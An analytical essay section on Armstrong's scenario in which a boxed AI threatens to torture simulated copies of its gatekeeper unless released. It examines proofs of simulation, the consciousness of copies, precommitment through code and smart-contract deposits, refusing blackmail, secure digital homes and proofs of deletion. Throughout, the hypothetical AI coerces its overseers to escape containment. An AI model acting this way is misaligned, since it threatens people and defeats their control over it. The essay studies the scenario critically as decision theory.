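A trace can include every beat of a simulated heart, but only as numbers that describe a heart. If the target believes that consciousness requires a living body, she doesn't have to check the proof, because the threatener has already said that the copies are computer programs, which in her view feel nothing.

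### Does making the proof run the mind again?

After a server has written a reply with Sable, Solberg's prover computes each layer's values three more times, first to commit to them, then to prove that they fit together, and finally to reveal the parts that the verifier's random checks select. If every pass through a conscious program produces an experience, a target who asks for a proof causes three more experiences.

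*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) raises a similar puzzle about a computer that does every calculation twice for reliability. Anyone who counts duplicate simulations separately seems to have to say that the computer contains two observers. In Aaronson's version, the computer runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote. On Bostrom's Duplication view, the three runs would produce three separate experiences, and on Unification they would produce only one.

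The prover's passes may not be full repetitions, though. The prover processes the finished text all at once and goes through the layers backward while making the proof. It also recomputes each layer from a stored record of that layer's input, which breaks the causal chain between layers that a functionalist might care about. The first of the three passes is closest to an ordinary run, because it has to go through the layers from first to last to create those records.

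For a 4,096-token text, recomputing all 64 layers takes less than three of the 92.5 seconds of proving time. Much of the rest is arithmetic on polynomials at random points, where the values don't correspond to any state the program was in, so even a functionalist has little reason to think that this part produces any experience.

Aaronson imagines a quantum computer that runs a simulated brain forward and then exactly backward to erase its intermediate results. He asks whether the brain has the same experience twice, has a second one in reverse, or has none because the procedure changes nothing. If his suggestion about irreversible records is right, the brain has no experience. He also wonders whether someone could "untorture" a simulated person by reversing the computation.

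A target who cares about the copies should be careful about which proofs she requests. If the prover's passes count as experiences, asking for proof that the threatener tortured a copy could cause the copy to be tortured three more times. Rerunning the copy to check the claim could also repeat the torture. She could instead ask for a proof about the five minutes before the threat, and only for a small random sample of the copies.

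If she fears she is a copy, the extra passes matter only when there are few copies. With a single copy, counting three complete repetitions as well as the original run would raise her credence in being simulated from 1/2 to 4/5. With a million copies, her credence would hardly change.

### If the copies feel nothing

If the copies aren't conscious, a conscious target can't be one of them. Suppose she is certain that a million accurate copies are running but thinks there is only a 50% chance that such programs are conscious. If they are, she is almost certainly a copy, and if they aren't, she is the original. Her credence in being a copy is therefore about 50%, and it would stay there even if the threatener ran a billion copies.

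*Killing Science Fiction* (2019) argues that conscious states can't be copied or repeated, which gives the target another reason to think she is the original. It points out that physicalism doesn't imply that they can be. If the paper is right, the threatener might create a new conscious being, but not one in exactly her state of mind.

An unconscious copy would also print "I am conscious, so I must be the original", and it would be wrong. This doesn't undermine the argument when the target makes it, because if the copies feel nothing, everyone who has an experience and reasons this way reaches the right answer. The weak point is the assumption that the copies feel nothing. The target can't verify it by noticing that she feels something, because a conscious copy would notice the same thing.

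Some decision theorists would say that the skeptic still can't ignore the unconscious copies. If they are faithful, they go through the same reasoning and reach the same decision as she does, so she should choose as if she were deciding for all of them. That may be the right way to choose, but if she and a million unconscious copies all refuse, the threatener can run its torture program on every copy without causing any pain.

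The link between the decisions matters more before the threatener sends the threat. The threatener could run an unconscious copy of the target first and send the threat only if the copy gave in. If the target would refuse, so would her copy, and a threatener who wants her to give in would have less reason to threaten her. So if the copies are unconscious, the link gives her a reason to be someone who refuses.

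If the copies are conscious, the same link means that when she refuses, a million of them refuse too, and each refusal could lead to real torture. She therefore can't use the link to avoid the question of whether they feel anything. A low probability doesn't remove the problem either, because even a 1% chance that all million copies are conscious gives an expected 10,000 victims.

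## Will the harm be carried out? Binding code, secure homes and proofs of deletion

The fifth claim is that the threatener will torture the copies if Dave refuses. Suppose the first four claims are true, so the threatener is running a million conscious copies of Dave, and Dave has just refused. Torturing the copies now would use a great deal of computing time and couldn't change his answer.

The claim would be easier to believe if the threatener had precommitted, meaning it had bound itself in advance to a later action, whatever it would then prefer. The skeptic would want proof of that too. Without that proof, the threatener might show her what it has done in the past.

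### A record of earlier refusals

A threatener could prove that it tortured earlier copies that refused, if someone first defined the harm as a computation. For example, the definition might be that after a copy printed "no", the program set the signals from the copy's simulated pain nerves to their maximum for one simulated hour. The trace contains those signals, but whether the copy felt them falls under the fourth claim.

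The threatener might show Dave only the runs that suit it. Dave can prevent this by having it commit to every run in which a copy refused, then picking 100 of those runs at random to check, as with counting copies. If all 100 ended in torture, the threatener probably spared fewer than 5% of the copies that refused.

Even a perfect record of carrying out the threat is weak evidence of what the threatener will do after the next refusal. The threatener tortured the earlier copies to have something to show the original Dave, and that reason is gone once he has seen the record and refused. The record is better evidence if the threatener plans to threaten other people later and wants them to believe the threats.

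Dave should worry more if he is a copy, because the threatener may still be collecting cases to show the original, and Dave's refusal would add one. He should also think carefully before asking for a record, since a threatener without one would have to torture someone to produce it.

### Code that would carry out the threat

A programmer can prove in Lean that a certain program will start its torture routine whenever it reads a refusal. The proof is about the code, so it holds for every run, including future ones. It doesn't show that anyone will run the program, or that the threatener won't replace it with a less harmful one.

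Publishing source code therefore binds nobody. If the threatener is itself an AI, it can show Dave a file and claim that it is its own code, but Dave can't tell from the file whether that is true. If Dave trusts the chip, attestation could show him that a machine is running the code in the file, but the machine's owner can still stop the program afterward.

To bind itself, the threatener would have to give up its power to stop the program, perhaps by putting the machine out of its own reach. Somebody else could probably still reach the machine, though, and would have no reason to let the torture start. In Armstrong's story, the AI's makers have always been able to stop it, because they can switch off the AI along with any program it has bound itself to run.

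### A deposit that the threatener loses by showing mercy

A smart contract is a program that the computers in a blockchain network run together. It can hold money and release it only under conditions its code sets. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) points out that it can be rational to deploy a contract that commits you to act irrationally in some situations, because the commitment makes an otherwise empty threat credible.

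A contract can't torture anyone, but it can make the threatener lose money if they spare the copies. The threatener would pay a deposit into the contract, which would destroy the money unless it received, by a deadline, either a statement signed by Dave that he has complied or a proof that the threatener has tortured the copies. Suppose that torturing one copy for a year uses $500 of computing time and that the deposit is $1,000.

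| After Dave refuses | Without a deposit | With a $1,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener tortures the copy | Loses $500 | Loses $500 |
| The threatener does nothing | Loses nothing | Loses $1,000 |

The deposit changes what the threatener prefers to do only if it is larger than the cost of the torture, and for Armstrong's threat that cost would be enormous. Solberg's figures imply that writing 4,096 tokens without a proof costs about two-thirds of a cent. If a second of a copy's life took only as much computation as ten tokens, which is probably far too low, a year would cost about $500. A thousand years for each of a million copies would then cost about $500 billion.

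A smaller threat would be much easier to back with money. If Dave fears only for himself and the threatener tortures one copy for two years, INDIFFERENCE gives Dave a one-half chance of being that copy, or one expected year of torture, at a cost of $1,000. Torturing a million copies for a year each also gives him about one expected year, but it costs $500 million. The large number in Armstrong's threat would mainly frighten someone who cares about the copies themselves.

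Dave would have to read the contract carefully. "Destroy" has to mean sending the deposit where nobody can spend it, because otherwise the threatener could forfeit it to another of its own accounts. The contract can also only check whether a proof meets its definition of torture, not whether anyone is being tortured. The threatener would look for the least demanding computation that meets the definition, which might be a few lines of code with a variable called "pain".

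The people who run the blockchain can also undo a contract if enough of them agree. In 2016, attackers used a bug in an investment fund on Ethereum to take about $50 million, and most of the network moved to a version of the ledger that gave the investors their money back. The people who run a blockchain might well do the same to stop a contract that rewards torture.

The target can use contracts too. She could deposit her savings in one that destroys them if she ever signs a statement of compliance. According to *Game theory on the blockchain*, being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because a player with nothing to gain can deploy an empty contract. The first contract can also depend on the second one's terms, so whichever side deploys first could make its contract respond to the other's.

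### Why look at the proof?

Readers of Armstrong's post argued about this problem in 2010, after one of them suggested that the AI could prove it had precommitted. Wei Dai asked whether most people would be too dumb to understand such a proof. Even if Dave understood it, he would still have to wonder whether the AI had planted a flaw he wasn't clever enough to find.

Dave can have a proof checker such as Lean check every line of the proof for him, but he still needs to understand the statement it proves, and the checker could have a bug. Tristan Stérin used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for bugs in proof checkers, and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of something false. The developers fixed the bugs, but a superhuman AI might know of another.

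Wei Dai then suggested a simpler response: Dave could refuse to read the proof, so that it couldn't make the threat credible to him. Wei Dai soon noticed that an AI could refuse too, so this option doesn't depend on being human or slow. That left the question of why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's precommitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one.

Someone replied that the AI has already precommitted to carry out the threat even if Dave refuses to inspect its code. Wei Dai agreed that he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked what chain of reasoning or cause and effect would lead him to believe it rather than the opposite. The reply includes no explanation, and the code can't serve as evidence because Dave hasn't looked at it.

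The best answer is probably that Dave could work out what a clever AI would do. But the AI can also work out what a clever Dave would do, and if it concludes that he won't look, it has no reason to bind itself. Each would like the other to respond as if its opponent's choice were already fixed, and their reasoning doesn't settle who goes first. Another reader wanted to avoid a different kind of proof, and proposed precommitting to run away screaming from any agent that offered evidence that it could simulate the reader perfectly.

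Economists have studied a less alarming version of this puzzle. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example with two firms. A leader chooses to produce a normal or a large amount, and then a follower chooses how much to produce. If the follower can see that the leader has committed to the large amount, it does best to cut back, and the leader earns 7 and the follower 2. If neither can see what the other does, both produce the normal amount and earn 6 each.

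Now suppose the follower has to pay a small fee to look. A follower that was certain the leader had chosen the large amount would learn nothing by looking, so it would save the fee and cut its output. But then the leader could secretly produce the normal amount and earn 10. The commitment therefore fails, and both firms earn 6 again. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if looking requires even a small fee, the players earn what they would have earned if looking were impossible.

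Dave's chance of looking doesn't have to be zero. In the two-firm example, a stable outcome in which the leader commits exists only if the follower has at least a three in four chance of seeing the leader's choice. If that chance is two in three or less, the only stable outcome is the one in which both firms earn 6. The thresholds for a threat would depend on what each side stood to gain or lose.

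Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that commitments are so fragile in practice. The argument requires a follower who is certain what the leader will do, but real people are usually unsure how rational others are or what they want, which gives them a reason to check even when checking takes effort. Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Dave knows very little about what the AI wants, so he would probably be tempted to check.

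Reading the proof might not hurt Dave if he could do it secretly. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, the follower in the two-firm example is harmed by the leader knowing that it has extra information, not by the information itself. So Dave would do best to read the proof while the AI believed that he hadn't. But an AI that can run an accurate copy of him can find out whether he would read it secretly.

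It might also print the proof in the middle of the conversation, or have someone read it out on the news. Refusing to look works only if the target can avoid seeing the proof and the threatener knows she will avoid it. Refusing helps only by deterring threats, so it does nothing for copies that the threatener is already torturing.

### Ignoring blackmail

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that he always presses the reset button in situations like Dave's, and would therefore never find himself in one. Wei Dai pointed out that speed wouldn't save the copies, because the AI could have simulated Dave's decision and tortured them, or not, before he reached for the button. Yudkowsky explained that he wasn't relying on speed, because an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him knows that he will reset it, and so has no reason to make the threat.

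The same argument came up in the case of unconscious copies, and it gets stronger as the copies get more accurate. Yudkowsky thought the right general policy was to ignore all blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides, though he said he didn't know how to derive this policy from a theory of rational choice.

Some readers replied that a blackmailer could also precommit, by threatening everybody, whatever they are likely to do, and carrying out the threat against anyone who refused. If it met Yudkowsky, both would lose, since he wouldn't give in and it would use up resources on the torture. One reader thought that whoever made their precommitment known first would have the advantage. Another answered that the two policies aren't equivalent, because blackmailing people who never give in doesn't achieve what a blackmailer wants. That seems right if nearly everyone refuses, but if most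 people give in, the blackmailer could still gain overall despite getting nothing from Yudkowsky.

The arithmetic is discouraging when the prize is large. Let *y* be the chance that the target gives in, V the value of success to the threatener, and C the cost of carrying out the threat. A threatener that has truly bound itself gains on average if

*y*V > (1 − *y*)C.

With *y* at 1%, success has to be worth more than 99 times the cost of the torture. At $500 for one copy-year, that is $49,500, and an AI might value its freedom at far more. A policy of refusing deters such an AI only if the AI thinks its chance of success is almost zero. An accurate simulation could convince it of that, but a rough model probably couldn't.

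Blackmail is also hard to define. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop in return for something. One reader argued that the offer is a threat if the AI began the torture in order to make the offer, and a trade if it simply enjoys torture. Someone replied that this was right, but that one would have to look arbitrarily far back in the AI's history, since it could have decided a billion years ago to enjoy torture in order to have something to sell.

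Wei Dai thought there was an obvious baseline, the outcome in which each side acts without trying to influence the other. A threat pushes someone below that baseline. Another commenter saw no reason in decision theory to treat "doing nothing" as special, and Wei Dai conceded that he was relying on intuition. Dave's case is easier because the AI told him why it would torture the copies.

A last objection is that the AI could choose different victims, simulating people who are like Yudkowsky in most ways but wouldn't press the button. He would have little reason to fear that he was one of them, but he might still care about them.

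### A home that its host can't alter

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks how a person who exists as software could stay safe even if an enemy had her code. She would live in a virtual home where she controls what she sees, hears and feels, and decides which messages to let in.

The design relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Christiano would combine the person and her home into one scrambled program, a controller that contains a secret key. The host's computer stores her state of mind between steps, but only in encrypted form. At each step, the controller does the following.

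1. It checks that the stored state carries a valid signature made with the secret key.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It runs the person and her home for one step, using any new message from outside.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state and hands it back, along with anything she wants to say.

If the host edited her memories, the signature would become invalid and the controller would reject the state. The host also can't move her to a torture chamber, because the home is part of the scrambled program.

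Obfuscation is too slow to be practical for now. Christiano puts the slowdown at something like ten billion times. He suggests obfuscating only a small controller, which would supervise a much larger computation under homomorphic encryption. He guesses that this encryption might eventually slow the person down by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Proofs could also help by letting the controller check work done by an untrusted computer. He can imagine the overhead for that part ending up closer to 2 times than 100. Solberg's proofs take about ten times as much GPU time as writing the text, so this guess doesn't look unreasonable. For the whole design, he wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 2, but he also finds 10,000 plausible.

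A copy in a secure home should be able to rely on resettably sound proofs, because the host can rewind her but can't read her secret key.

The host can still do a lot of harm. It can pause her forever or stop running her. It can also save a snapshot of her and restart from it with a billion different messages until one gets the reaction it wants, then continue from there. It might find a message that exploits a bug in the home, or one that persuades her to hand over her own source code.

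### Keeping a copy to one timeline

To prevent such experiments, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device with its own secret key and a counter. When the host sends a message, the device signs it together with the counter's current value, then increases the counter by one. The controller accepts a message only if the signed value matches the step she has reached.

Suppose the host sends "good morning" at step 4,017. It dislikes her answer, so it restores her to step 4,017 and tries "your sister is dead" instead. The device has already advanced to step 4,018 and won't sign anything else for step 4,017, so the controller won't run. The host needs her permission and another device to create a second copy.

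Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The controller hashes the new message, together with the list of devices for the next step, into a 100-bit string. Each bit determines which secret the host reveals from one of 100 devices. A different message would give a different string, so the host would need the other secret from at least one device that has already revealed one.

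Both versions depend on hardware that is secure even against its owner, and attested chips have not been. Christiano thinks a small quantum computer could replace the trusted devices, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. He gives the idea at least an 85% chance of working, but says an expert would have to complete it. The scheme would fail against an enemy with a quantum computer large enough to simulate the whole person.

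The counter doesn't stop the host from replaying past steps, which matters to a skeptic worried about torture. The host keeps the signed message for step 4,017, so it can feed it to her again and get exactly the same result. If she once spent an hour grieving over bad news, the host could repeat that hour a million times, and on Bostrom's Duplication view each repetition would be another hour of grief.

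| What the host might do | Home alone | Home with a signed counter |
|---|---|---|
| Change her surroundings or memories | Prevented | Prevented |
| Restore a snapshot and try a new message | Possible | Prevented |
| Start a copy that lives a different life | Possible | Only with her permission |
| Repeat a past run exactly | Possible | Possible |
| Pause or stop her | Possible | Possible |
| Persuade her to give up her code | Possible | Possible, but without retries |

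None of this protects Dave from a threatener that has built its own copy of him, because the threatener has the unscrambled program and no reason to give it a secure home. Dave has to be protected before anyone untrusted gets an unprotected copy. Christiano's instructions end with the person distributing her home and "hopefully" destroying the other copies. The quantum version has the same limit, since an enemy with a copy from before the setup could repeat the setup for as many copies as it liked.

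A threatener could also use this method to obfuscate a copy together with her torture. It would then be unable to remove the torture from the program, because obfuscation would protect a home built for torture as well as it protects a comfortable one. This would limit what the threatener could do to the copy, but it could still decline to run the program, so a deposit would have to commit it to running it.

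### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

A threat also includes a promise to leave the copies alone if the target complies. In the illustration at the start, the first four claims had a joint probability of 0.009, and harm after a refusal had a probability of 0.3. Suppose that harm after compliance has a probability of 0.1. Complying then reduces the risk of harm from 0.0027 to 0.0009, so a target who does everything the threatener demands still removes only two-thirds of the risk.

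Several of Armstrong's readers thought the second figure should be much higher for Dave. An AI that threatens torture to get out of a box is unlikely to become kind once it is out, and it would then have far more computing power. If harm is at least as likely after he complies as after he refuses, he should refuse even if he believes everything else.

The threatener could offer to delete the copies and the program, but no question can confirm the deletion, because anyone who has a file can behave exactly like someone who doesn't. By contrast, Filecoin can check that a provider has a file by asking for pieces of it, because only someone with the data can answer.

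The same problem affects deposits. A contract can require proof that torture took place, since a trace of it exists, but not proof that none took place, because the threatener could always leave out a trace. So a threatener can at least partly commit itself to carrying out the torture, but has no similar way to commit itself to refraining.

*Proofs of secure erasure* get around the problem for a single device by filling its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed them in 2010 for small embedded devices such as sensors. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the entire memory, then asks for an answer that depends on all of it. In the simplest version, the device sends everything back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept even 100 bits of old data would have to guess 100 bits of the new data, and its chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 10^30.

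The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and that the device has no contact with any other during the test. These conditions are reasonable for a sensor on a workbench. But a program the size of Sable's main test model takes up about 32 gigabytes, so a threatener could copy it to a cheap memory stick before the test and still pass. The makers of the boxed AI could meet the conditions, because they know what is in their machine and what it connects to. However, they would also have to overwrite the AI, and would then hardly need its cooperation.

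Quantum physics allows proof of deletion in one special case. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a scheme in 2020 in which the sender stores an encrypted message in quantum particles. Each particle can store a bit in one of two ways, and reading it the wrong way destroys the bit. The sender stores the encrypted message in some particles the first way and random check bits in the rest the second way, and keeps secret which particles are which.

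To prove deletion, the holder reads every particle in the second way and reports the results. This destroys the message and reveals the check bits, which the sender compares with her own list. A holder who had tried to keep the message by reading the particles in the first way would have to guess the check bits, and with 100 of them, his chance of success is again about one in 10^30. After a correct report, the holder can't recover the message even if he later gets the key. In 2022, Alexander Poremba extended the idea to homomorphic encryption, so that a server could compute on data it can't read and then prove it had deleted the data.

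A clinic could someday use this to store Dave's brain scan with a company it doesn't trust, and the company could later prove that it no longer had the scan. Dave would still have to trust the clinic, which had the scan before it was encrypted. Like the clinic, the threatener has had a readable version from the beginning, because it built the program. It could have made a copy at any time before Dave agreed to its demands.
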